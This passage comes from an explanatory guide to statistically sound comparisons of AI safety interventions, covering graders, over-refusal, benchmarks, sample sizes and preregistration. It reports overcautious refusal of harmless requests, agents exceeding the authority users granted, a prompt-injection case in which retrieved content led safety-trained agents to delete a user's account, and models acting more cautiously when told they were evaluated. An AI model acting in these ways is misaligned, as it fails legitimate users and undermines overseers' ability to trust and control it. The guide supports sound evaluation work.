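To avoid this, the researcher must decide what a good answer looks like before running the test. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends involving clinicians and other specialists, especially for borderline cases. It also recommends splitting a complicated judgement into parts that a grader can pass or fail separately. For the distressed users, the parts might be whether the answer withheld the method, whether it acknowledged the person's distress, and whether it pointed to human help.

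The length of the conversation matters too. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from the November guidance in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they show that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore judges the whole conversation and fails the model if any answer in it is inappropriate.

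If a conversation counts as failed when any turn fails, the failure rate depends on the number of turns. A model with an independent 3% chance of failing at each turn will fail about 14% of five-turn conversations (1 − 0.97⁵). The arms being compared therefore need conversations of the same length, or the arm with longer conversations will look less safe even when its failure rate per turn is the same.

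### The outcomes to record

Failure rate is the obvious first measure, but a comparison also needs to measure severity. Suppose two versions of the shop's chatbot each leak customer information in 20 of 1,000 tests. One gives out the customer's town, while the other gives out a street address and phone number. To combine these into a single severity score, somebody has to decide how many leaked towns are as bad as one leaked street address and phone number. The developer can avoid this by reporting the number of failures at each level of severity. If she also wants a weighted total, she should publish the weights.

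Measuring over-refusal requires two sets of harmless requests. One should contain requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a customer asking which address the shop has on file for her, to test whether an arm can distinguish the two. The other should be a sample of ordinary requests, to estimate the share of customers the chatbot wrongly turns away. Requests of the first kind are rare in most businesses, so the refusal rate on them will greatly overstate that share.

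A safety intervention can reduce a system's useful performance, and the developer should measure that loss on the work the system does. A general maths test won't show that a shop's chatbot has become worse at explaining the returns policy. A general test is still useful for a model with many uses, since nobody can test every use.

Latency is the delay that an intervention adds. An average can hide long delays on a few requests, so the developer should also report the delay on the slowest 5%. An output classifier that has to read the complete answer can leave a customer with a blank screen for several seconds, even if total computing time barely changes.

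Financial cost includes the initial cost and the running cost. If preference training costs $5,000 once and a classifier costs 50 cents per thousand requests, the classifier is cheaper up to ten million requests and more expensive after that. The expected traffic therefore belongs in the report with the result.

### How over-refusal changes the winner

Suppose the shop's developer tests her two interventions and finds that the classifier arm leaks an address in 2% of address-fishing requests and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The prompt arm leaks an address in 5% of address-fishing requests and refuses 2% of harmless ones. If she counts only leaks, the classifier looks better.

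Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests a week, of which 100 are attempts to extract addresses. The classifier would allow 2 leaks and turn away 1,188 honest customers. The prompt would allow 5 leaks and turn away 198. The classifier would therefore prevent three more leaks a week than the prompt but turn away 990 more honest customers, or 330 for each additional leak prevented.

The developer can write the total harm as

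harm = w × leaks + wrongful refusals

where w is the number of wrongful refusals that she considers as bad as one leak. If w is 100, the harm is 1,388 with the classifier and 698 with the prompt, so the prompt wins. If w is 1,000, the figures are 3,188 and 5,198, and the classifier wins. The ranking changes at 330. A shop whose customers include people hiding from violent former partners might reasonably set w far higher than that.

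The mix of requests matters as much as w. If half of the 10,000 requests were attacks, the classifier would prevent 150 leaks and cause 500 extra refusals, or about 3 refusals per leak prevented. Many tests use similar numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so adding up the errors in such a test makes over-refusal seem about a hundred times less important than it would be in this shop. The developer should measure the two error rates separately and then apply them to her own mix of requests.

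There is another arbitrary choice in this example. The 12% came from one setting of the classifier's threshold. A more lenient one would refuse fewer customers and leak more addresses. A system prompt has no numerical threshold, but the developer can write several versions, from permissive to strict. A trade-off curve shows the results across all of these settings, with over-refusal on one axis and leaks on the other. These invented figures are points on two such curves:

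| Harmless requests refused | Leaks with the prompt | Leaks with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 12% |
| 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 12% | 4% | 2% |

The curves cross at 5%. The prompt would have won if the developer had capped each arm's refusals of harmless requests at 2%, and the classifier would have won with a cap of 12%. The curves show both results, so a team with a different tolerance for refusals can read off the result for its own limit. If one curve had been lower throughout, that intervention would have been better at every level of over-refusal, and nobody would have needed to agree on a limit.

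An intervention with only one setting appears as a single point, but readers can still see whether its rival has a setting that leaks less without refusing more. The area under the curve, which researchers sometimes use as a summary, is unhelpful here because it includes settings that no shop would use, such as one that refuses half its customers.

Tightening a refusal threshold trades fewer harmful responses for more unnecessary refusals, whereas a better intervention improves the tradeoff itself. Anthropic claimed such an improvement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, saying it made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals while keeping strong safeguards against harmful content. Measuring only responses to harmful requests would have missed the improvement.

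### What safety benchmarks measure

Most researchers take at least some of their outcomes from existing benchmarks, and a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what its scores depend on. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that many safety scores correlate with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety. On a truthfulness quiz, for example, a model that knows more facts will give more true answers, even if it is no more honest.

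Starting every arm from the same model removes much of this problem, but a training intervention can still raise a safety score by making the model more capable in general. The comparator trained further on ordinary data helps detect this.

Later work has looked at how safety scores relate to one another. The largest study is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published in August 2026. They ran 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 questions and analysed the results with a method from educational testing.

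Item response theory starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a pass or fail in every cell. Nobody knows in advance how difficult the questions are or how much of the trait each model has. But if only the models with strong overall records pass a question, it is probably difficult, and if a model passes many difficult questions, it probably has a lot of the trait. The method estimates both at once, looking for the values that best explain the whole table. The version in this study uses the formula

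P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's trait, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If θ is one unit higher than b, the chance is 88% for a question with a discrimination of 2, but only 62% for one with a discrimination of 0.5. Almost every model passes a very easy question, so the result says little about any of them.

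Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each model a trait estimate for each benchmark, then looked for underlying factors in the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so averaging them into one safety score would hide how models differ on each.

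Refusal strictness is the most important of the three for anyone comparing interventions. Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.89. But both scores were negatively correlated, at between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. So a model can often improve its HarmBench score by refusing more of everything. Reporting OR-Bench-Hard alongside HarmBench would reveal this, whereas adding SORRY-Bench would provide little new information.

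The factor names deserve some caution, as the authors acknowledge. Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, fell into the same factor as a truthfulness quiz instead of joining the other refusal tests. The contextual harm factor is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers scored by searching answers for set phrases. The scoring method may therefore account for part of what these two have in common.

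The study also found that much shorter tests can reproduce some benchmark scores. An adaptive test uses the model's answers so far to pick the next question that should reveal most about it. This is usually a question with high discrimination that the model has about an even chance of passing. About ten such questions were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. They reduced the amount of testing by 97% to 99% and closely reproduced the full rankings, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage faded as tests got longer, and with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also found that adaptive testing works on safety benchmarks, even though these cover very different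 harms and many models score near the top.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to compare training interventions. This makes sense during tuning, when a researcher wants a rough score for each of 50 versions, but is much riskier for the final result. The study ranked models ranging from small open ones to leading commercial ones, whereas two arms built on one model may differ by only a few points. An intervention may also change which questions are difficult. If a model has been trained specifically to refuse questions about explosives, a ten-question test that happens to include three such questions will give it too high a score.

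The same method can reveal whether a provider has changed the model halfway through a comparison, so running a short test on the unmodified arm at the beginning and end is an easy precaution. In the study, a 40-question test could tell apart 99.5% of the pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The researchers also told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, and a combination of two checks caught 94% to 97% of these runs. A model trained to evade the checks might be much harder to catch.

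Even one benchmark can mix several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four parts of Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard that seemed to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Current models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the questions in three of them, which made those three close to useless for comparing the models. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still separated the models clearly.

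Stewart and colleagues then found that a single trait could not explain the HarmBench results of 81 models. A statistical model with three traits was clearly better at predicting held-out results. The traits were for direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The copyright requests stood out most. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with whether it would explain how to make a nerve agent.

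The audit also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse. The models still differed on 13 questions, but on only one after the researchers scored the three kinds of request separately. This suggests that most of the apparent differences came from using a combined score, although the matching could also have hidden real differences between the developers. The audit used HELM's scores from two model graders, so HarmBench's own classifier might have produced different results.

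A comparison of interventions should report results separately for the three kinds of HarmBench request. Otherwise, an intervention that only stops a model from reciting lyrics could score higher than one that stops it from helping with weapons.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Some newer benchmarks build over-refusal into the headline score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks. The index includes harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

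This combined score is clearly better than a refusal rate, but its weight reflects the same judgement as w in the shop example. Suppose an ordinary average gave refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90, the same as one that achieved 90% on both. A model that refused everything would still score 67. Anyone using a combined score to compare interventions should publish the two rates beside it.

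Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse material and help with chemical weapons. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where the right answer depends heavily on context. The shop's developer would therefore learn nothing from the index about leaked addresses. The company plans to add malicious tool calls, deception and sycophancy later. Self-harm is included, but a curt refusal and one that offers a helpline count the same in a refusal rate.

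Testing conditions also differ between models. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because someone with bad intentions could do the same. But it means a gap in the index, like the one between Alder's and Birch's chatbots, may come from a safety classifier rather than from the models themselves.

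### Whether an agent stays within its authority

An agent can cause harm without writing anything harmful. If a customer asks a shop's agent to refund one order and it refunds all her orders, every message may still be polite. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that scores based on refusing and complying cannot detect this type of failure, because the failure depends on whether the action exceeded the authority the user granted.

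One proposal is to record three things about each action. Competence means the action accomplished what the user wanted, restraint means it stayed within the granted authority, and resistance means it didn't obey an attacker's instructions. Under this proposal, an action is safe only if all three hold. The usual score depends only on whether the request was harmful and whether the agent refused it. Two agents that complete the same harmless task therefore get the same score, even if one opened a single folder and the other gave itself access to the whole account.

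Whether a measure counts actions that exceed the model's authority could easily decide a comparison. Suppose two arms each complete 90 of 100 harmless tasks and refuse all 100 attacks, but the first exceeds its authority in 40 of the completed tasks and the second in 5. They tie on a refuse-or-comply score, although most businesses would strongly prefer the second.

Li and Zhao also cite evidence that safety training can backfire. In one experiment, content retrieved by an agent contained a hidden instruction to "demonstrate" a feature by deleting a user's account. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist such attacks complied in 78% of attacks of this kind, apparently because the attacks lacked the wording it had learned to associate with danger. Models trained this way also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model.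 A test that measured only familiar attacks would have missed both problems.

Li and Zhao also claim that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, because the limits of its authority don't appear in the text the model reads. This seems too strong, since a developer can write the limits into the prompt, and the original model refused the deletion without any outside check. A comparison should include, as separate arms, a trained model and their preferred remedy, a separate program that checks each action against a list of permissions.

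Developers can already act on their argument about measurement, which doesn't depend on that claim. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests for GPT-6.2, some of which check whether agents exceed their permissions in realistic work environments. To do the same, the shop's developer would list the records and tools each test task requires, log what the agent uses, and count every action outside that list.

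### Checking the grader

Most teams can't afford to have people read tens of thousands of answers, so they use a model grader, a language model that marks another model's answers. Graders make mistakes, some of which depend on an answer's style. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that graders may overlook harmful information, give longer answers higher marks or favour models from their own company. A grader may also pass a dangerous answer because it contains a warning.

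These errors are especially damaging in a comparison, because interventions often change a model's style. Suppose experts would find 100 harmful answers among 1,000 from each of two arms, so that neither arm is safer. In the first arm, a system prompt makes the model begin its answers with a warning, and the grader misses 40 of the harmful ones. It misses only 10 in the second arm. The reported failure rates are therefore 6% and 9%, and the prompt appears to have cut failures by a third.

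The usual check could easily miss this. The grader agrees with the experts on 1,950 of the 2,000 answers, or 97.5%, but a grader that marked every answer safe would agree with them 90% of the time. The comparison depends on how often the grader marks harmful answers safe and how often it marks harmless ones harmful, measured separately in each arm. If these rates are the same in both arms, the grader will usually shrink the difference between the arms but keep their ranking. If the rates differ, it can create a difference or reverse one.

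To measure them, the researcher takes a random sample of answers from every arm, removes anything that identifies the arm, and asks at least two experts to mark each answer independently. The researcher first checks how often the experts agree, because a grader can't be checked against a standard that the experts dispute. If they disagree often, the marking instructions probably need revising. The sample also has to be large enough to include the grader's mistakes. In the example, the 40 missed answers are among 940 that the grader passed, so an expert who read 50 of those would expect to find only about two.

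With good estimates of the error rates, the researcher can correct the result. If s is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly condemns, then

true failure rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example f is zero, so the first arm's corrected rate is 0.06 / 0.60 and the second's is 0.09 / 0.90, both 10%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f, so the final result has to include their uncertainty.

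It is better to prevent the bias where possible. Anthropic advises grading with a different model from the ones under test, and lists a model grading itself or its relatives as a common fault in evaluations. Training can introduce the same problem less obviously. If the same grader chose the better answers for preference training, the trained arm has learned to produce answers that grader scores highly, which gives it an advantage over the classifier arm that may disappear when a person reads the answers. The final test therefore needs a grader that played no part in training or tuning. If no available grader makes similar errors in every arm, the experts should mark the final answers themselves, even if the test has to be smaller.

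## Planning the sample and analysing the results

Even with well-chosen outcomes and a reliable grader, one arm may score better than another by chance. Statistics can show how plausible that is, but only if the test is large enough. Safety tests are often too small because the worst failures are rare.

### How many trials each arm needs

The analyst starts with the smallest difference worth acting on. Suppose the shop's chatbot leaks an address in 2% of address-fishing requests, and the developer would pay for an intervention that cut this to 1%. She also has to choose two error rates. The significance level is the chance that the test reports a difference when there is none, by convention 5%. Power is the chance that it detects a difference that does exist, usually 80%. With these conventions, each arm needs roughly

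n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

trials, where p and q are the two failure rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For the shop, n is about 2,300. Halving a rarer failure takes far more trials to detect:

| Fall in failure rate | Trials per arm | Expected failures in the two arms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 | 39 and 20 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
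| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.02% to 0.01% | 235,000 | 47 and 24 |

The last row needs about 1,200 times as many trials as the first, but the expected number of failures hardly changes. To tell whether an intervention has halved a failure rate, a researcher has to see 60 or 70 failures, however many trials that takes.

Testing where failures are likely can save most of the work. If address-fishing requests are 1% of the shop's traffic and cause all its leaks, a leak rate of 2% on those requests is a rate of 0.02% on all requests. The developer can test 2,300 address-fishing requests per arm instead of 235,000 from ordinary traffic, then divide the leak rate by 100. This works only if the other 99% of requests cause no leaks, which she has to check separately.

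If a researcher checks 1,000 ordinary requests and finds no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So zero failures in n trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, and ruling out a leak rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a leak.

Two arms that both record zero failures may still differ in safety. After 300 trials without a failure in each arm, one could have a failure rate of 1% and the other 0.1%. Three failures against none is weak evidence of a difference, because if the arms were equally safe, all three would fall in the same arm a quarter of the time. The difference reaches the usual 5% significance level only at six failures against none.

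Some published safety tests are too small to detect modest changes. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how fine-tuning on bad medical advice changed two models' general behaviour. One test used 35 HarmBench questions, and the smallest change it could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 percentage points. Kaplan reports this minimum for representative comparisons, so readers can see how little a finding of "no change" on that test rules out. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, halving the minimum takes four times as many questions.

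### Pairing the prompts

Researchers can get more from the same number of trials by giving every arm the same prompts and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Suppose interventions A and B each face the same 1,000 prompts. A fails on 100 and B on 80, and they fail together on 60:

| | B is safe | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 880 | 20 |
| A fails | 40 | 60 |

An unpaired test uses only the totals, 100 and 80. It gives a p-value of about 0.12, meaning that two equally safe arms would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time. But this test assumes that each arm faced its own random sample of prompts, so it allows for the possibility that A's prompts happened to be harder, even though both arms faced the same prompts.

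McNemar's test, the standard paired test for pass-or-fail results, ignores the 940 prompts on which the arms agree, since these can't show which arm is safer. On the other 60, A alone failed 40 times and B alone 20 times. If the arms were equally safe, each of these prompts would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen only about 1% of the time:

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.58, so p is about 0.01

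The difference between the arms is still 2 points, but its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, falls from 1.28 points to 0.77. An unpaired test would need nearly three times as many prompts to be this precise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula:

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

Here r is the correlation between the two arms' scores, which is 0.64 in this example. Pairing helps when r is positive. For prompts it usually is, because a prompt that defeats one arm tends to defeat the other.

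Pairing training runs by random seed doesn't always make a comparison more precise. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared training a safety classifier by adjusting all its weights with training it by LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights and takes less compute. Both methods used the same 15 random seeds. The correlation between matched runs was −0.36, so pairing them widened the confidence interval.

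Pairing is also harder when each arm has its own adaptive attacker, because the attackers write different prompts. The researcher can still give both attackers the same list of goals, such as obtaining a particular customer's address, and pair the results by goal.

### Prompts, sampling and graders

A thousand prompts may contain much less information than the number suggests. Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one ten times. If a model fails one version of a scenario, it will probably fail others. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 1,000 prompts are worth

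1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182

independent ones. An analysis that ignores this will report a standard error less than half its true size. Miller found a similar problem in real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 when calculated as if the questions were independent, but 1.34 when the calculation allowed for the grouping.

The remedy is to treat each group as the unit of analysis. Kaplan used 30 questions with six wordings each and calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole questions, keeping the six wordings together. For jailbreaks, the group might be the template. A tester who inserts 200 harmful requests into one template learns a lot about that template but little about jailbreaks in general.

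Models also answer the same prompt differently each time. Asking each question several times reduces this noise, but the benefit of each extra answer soon becomes small. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Researchers who can afford more answers should therefore usually add new questions instead of repeating the same ones.

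Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, to remove the randomness. Doing so changes the system under test and can increase the variation between questions. If customers will use the chatbot at a temperature of 0.7, the developer should test it at 0.7.

Miller combines these considerations into one formula for the number of questions:

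n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is how much the true difference between the arms varies from question to question, σ² is the randomness in an arm's answers to one question, and K is the number of answers per question. A worked example in the paper gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a difference of 3 points, but the number should be about 730, because the variances and correlation assumed in the example make ω² equal to 1/12, not 1/9.

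Graders add noise as well as bias. In Kaplan's study, the grader marked 600 answers twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its noise accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would have reduced the noise much more than making the grader more consistent. Adding questions doesn't correct bias, however, such as a grader's preference for one arm's style.

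An easy way to check the whole procedure is to compare an arm with itself. Kaplan ran every arm twice on three sets of questions and calculated a 95% interval for each of the 120 differences, all of which should have been zero. By chance, about six intervals should have excluded zero, and three did. If 20 had, something would have been wrong with the analysis. Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, which is a good reason to run all the arms on the same server.

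### Variation between training runs

Training the same model twice on the same data produces two slightly different models, because chance determines some of the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A researcher comparing two identical methods with one model each could have reported a difference of 0.09.

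Suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 3 points and each arm has three runs. The standard error of the difference is then

√(3²/3 + 3²/3) = 2.4 points

however many prompts the researcher uses. With so few runs, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the arms would have to differ by nearly 7 points to reach the 5% significance level. If the prompts add another 0.8 points of error, the total is 2.6. Using 100 times as many prompts would only bring it back to 2.4, while doubling the number of runs would bring it down to 1.9. To detect a difference of 2 points with 80% power, each arm would need more than 35 runs.

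Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the estimand. A company choosing between two finished models can ignore it, because it will release one of those models. A claim that one training method is better than another has to account for it, because another run of either method could have turned out differently. Comparing two system prompts on a fixed model avoids the problem, since no training is involved.

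The amount of variation between runs differs from study to study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which isn't about safety, found that it was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using five methods, including DPO, with three seeds each. Its reported standard deviations on a maths test ranged from 0.22 to 1.78 points. These are somewhat too low because the paper divides by the number of runs, while the usual formula for a sample divides by one fewer. For a larger model, the paper reports a standard deviation of 2.0 from two DPO runs that scored 16.45 and 12.43, but the usual formula gives 2.8. Two runs are also too few to support the paper's suggestion that DPO becomes less stable as models grow.

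Large safety effects can exceed this noise. *DACE* (2026) introduces a safety-training method and compares it with an earlier one, MAGIC, using three seeds per method on one model. On a set of adversarial prompts, the average attack success rates differed by 12.8 points, while the standard deviations between runs were 0.7 and 1.6, so the difference is almost certainly real. The paper describes its core safety margins as one to two orders of magnitude larger than the spread between seeds, but on the four tests for which it spells out the comparison, the margin was only about 3 to 10 times the larger of the two standard deviations. It calls any ordering of the two methods on ordinary helpfulness and instruction following "noise", which is appropriately cautious.

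Retraining is expensive, so some researchers instead measure how much a trained model's answers vary. *SHARD* (2026), another safety-training paper, lacked the budget to retrain every model from several seeds, so it generated five sets of answers from the same trained models. It acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining. Error bars calculated this way show how much one model's answers vary, but they aren't evidence that the method would work again. If a team has the budget for only six training runs, it will usually learn more by testing two methods three times each than by testing six methods once each.

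### Why the winner looks too good

If researchers test many interventions and pick the one with the best score, that score is probably too high. If 150 interventions are equally good and each is measured with some error, the top scorer will look roughly 2.6 standard errors better than it is, by luck alone. With 200 pass-or-fail questions and a true pass rate of 50%, that is about 9 percentage points. The inflation is smaller with fewer interventions, about 1.5 standard errors for the best of ten and 1.2 for the best of five. It is also smaller when the interventions are tested on the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises every score and so doesn't affect which intervention wins.

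This is the main reason to distrust the headline score in studies such as Anthropic's, where agents tried about 150 methods for most failures. An ordinary confidence interval around the winning method's score doesn't help, because it is valid only if the researcher chose the method before seeing the results.

The winner therefore needs a fresh test, on prompts that played no part in choosing it. For example, in a preliminary run for Kaplan's study covering seven kinds of behaviour, harmful fine-tuning lowered one model's score for declining unnecessary power and resources by about 18 points. Kaplan chose to study this behaviour partly because the drop was so large, then wrote new questions for the main experiment, where the drop was 12 points. The two results are consistent because the first estimate was very imprecise, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points, but anyone who had published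 that estimate would have overstated the effect by half.

Fresh prompts may not be enough to test a training method, because the winning model could be an unusually good run of an ordinary method, and it would keep its advantage on any new prompts. The researcher should train the winning method again from new seeds before claiming that it is better. Taking the top five methods into the final test, instead of only the first, is also wise because the best method may well have come third or fourth through bad luck.

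### Testing many differences at once

Each extra test is another chance to find a difference that isn't there. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Comparing every pair of five arms takes ten tests, or 40 if the study measures four outcomes.

Holm's procedure controls the chance of any false positive. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With four tests, the limits are 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05. The analyst stops at the first p-value that misses its limit and counts only the earlier results as findings. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient, because it controls the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Its limits for four tests are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and the analyst accepts every result up to the largest p-value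 that meets its limit.

Suppose the four p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. Under Holm, only the first two are significant, because the third is above its threshold of 0.025. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, all four are significant, because the largest is below its threshold of 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg is more lenient, which is suitable for choosing which methods to study further, since a later test will catch the mistakes. Holm is better for a final result that a developer will act on.

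Either correction fails if the analyst leaves out the tests that found nothing. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that runs every pairwise comparison between models and corrects for all of them, which makes it harder to correct only for the interesting comparisons. The software also calculates sample sizes and clustered standard errors, so a small team has little excuse for skipping these steps.

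The best protection is to ask fewer questions. If the developer only wants to know whether either of two new interventions beats the current one, she needs two tests, not a comparison of every pair. Limiting subgroup comparisons is especially important. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to test the effect itself. A study with just enough prompts to show that a classifier works will usually be too small to show that it works better on jailbreaks than on plain requests.

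### Showing that a cheaper intervention is no worse

Sometimes a developer only wants to know whether she can save money without making the system less safe. Suppose the shop's classifier lets through 5% of address-fishing requests, and a smaller one costs a tenth as much. She tests each on a separate set of 500 requests, and each lets through 25. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.7 to +2.7 percentage points. The cheaper classifier could be letting through about 50% more of these requests than the expensive one, so finding no difference doesn't show that it is as safe.

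For a non-inferiority test, she must first choose a margin, which is the largest loss of safety she would accept for the saving. The shop gets about 100 address-fishing requests a week, so a margin of 1 percentage point means one extra leak a week. The cheap classifier passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for its extra leak rate is below 1 point. It would pass with an interval from −0.5 to +0.9. It would also pass with one from +0.2 to +0.9, even though that interval shows it is slightly worse.

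If the classifiers are in fact equally good, a test with 80% power needs about 7,500 requests per arm. If both classifiers fail on the same 4% of requests and each fails alone on another 1%, a paired test needs only about 1,600 shared requests.

The developer must base the margin on the harm and set it before seeing the results, or she will be tempted to choose one that the cheap classifier meets. Small losses can also add up. If she replaces the classifier five times, and each replacement is half a point worse than the last, each could pass a large enough test, yet leaks will have risen from 5% to 7.5%. She can prevent this by comparing each new version with the original.

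The test must also be able to detect a difference. If the requests are so easy that even an unprotected chatbot leaks nothing, any classifier will pass. Including the unprotected chatbot as a third arm shows whether the requests are hard enough.

A finding of no difference applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan compared two versions of a model that can reason in writing before it answers, one fine-tuned on correct medical advice and one on advice that was 75% harmful. With reasoning on, their scores for declining unnecessary power and resources differed by 1.2 points, and the 95% interval ran from 3.2 points worse to 1.4 points better. The whole interval was within the 5 points that Kaplan used as a reference, though the study had not formally fixed that limit in advance. With reasoning off, the harmful version scored 30 points lower. A company that tested only with reasoning on and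 then switched it off to save money would have missed this difference.

### Writing the analysis plan first

Most of these safeguards depend on decisions made before the results arrive. Preregistration means publishing those decisions with a date, usually on a public registry. A preregistered plan should state the comparator, the main outcome, the number of trials and training runs, the statistical test, any margin, and how to treat missing answers, because that choice can decide a close result. If a classifier times out on 50 of 1,000 requests, the analyst could count those 50 as refusals, count them as failures, or drop them, and might in good faith find reasons for whichever choice favours the expected winner.

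The plan also has to specify when testing stops. If the developer checks the results after each fifth of the trials and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, her chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. She can check as often as she likes if she sets a stricter threshold for each check in advance.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends specifying a single main outcome, or a combined one with justified weights. A trial can still measure other outcomes. For example, the shop's developer could make the leak rate her main outcome, require each arm to refuse no more than 2% of harmless requests, and report delay and cost without formal tests.

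Preregistration lets readers distinguish the tests a researcher planned from those added after seeing the data, and it still allows further analysis. Kaplan fixed the main comparison for each experiment in advance and labelled later analyses as exploratory. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* shows what to do when a planned test turns out to be a doubtful choice. Its main test assumed that the two training methods' results varied equally between seeds, but one method's results varied five times as much as the other's. The paper kept the planned test and reported two others alongside it, and all three led to the same conclusion.

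### What carries over from trials on people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the most detailed guidance on randomised trials in AI. Its 33 recommendations were written for human-uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. In a typical study, researchers might give a chatbot to half of a group of biology students and see whether they complete more laboratory tasks than the rest. The guidelines explicitly exclude benchmark tests, and nobody has yet checked whether following them produces better research.

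The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, takes a more practical approach. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and a later version, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, draw on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies. The interviews cover choosing a control group, recruiting participants and dealing with AI systems that change partway through a study. The later version deliberately omits statistical analysis because the interviewees' difficulties weren't statistical, so an analyst can't use it to work out how many trials to run.

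These studies tend to be small. The median across the 16 studies was 110 participants. Split into two equal groups, that is enough to detect a rise in success from about 37% to 63%, but not a much smaller one. The newer guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate, with a significance level of 0.005. At 80% power, this takes about 330 to 590 people in total.

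The advice carries over to comparisons of safety interventions to different degrees:

| Advice for trials on people | Use in a comparison of interventions |
|---|---|
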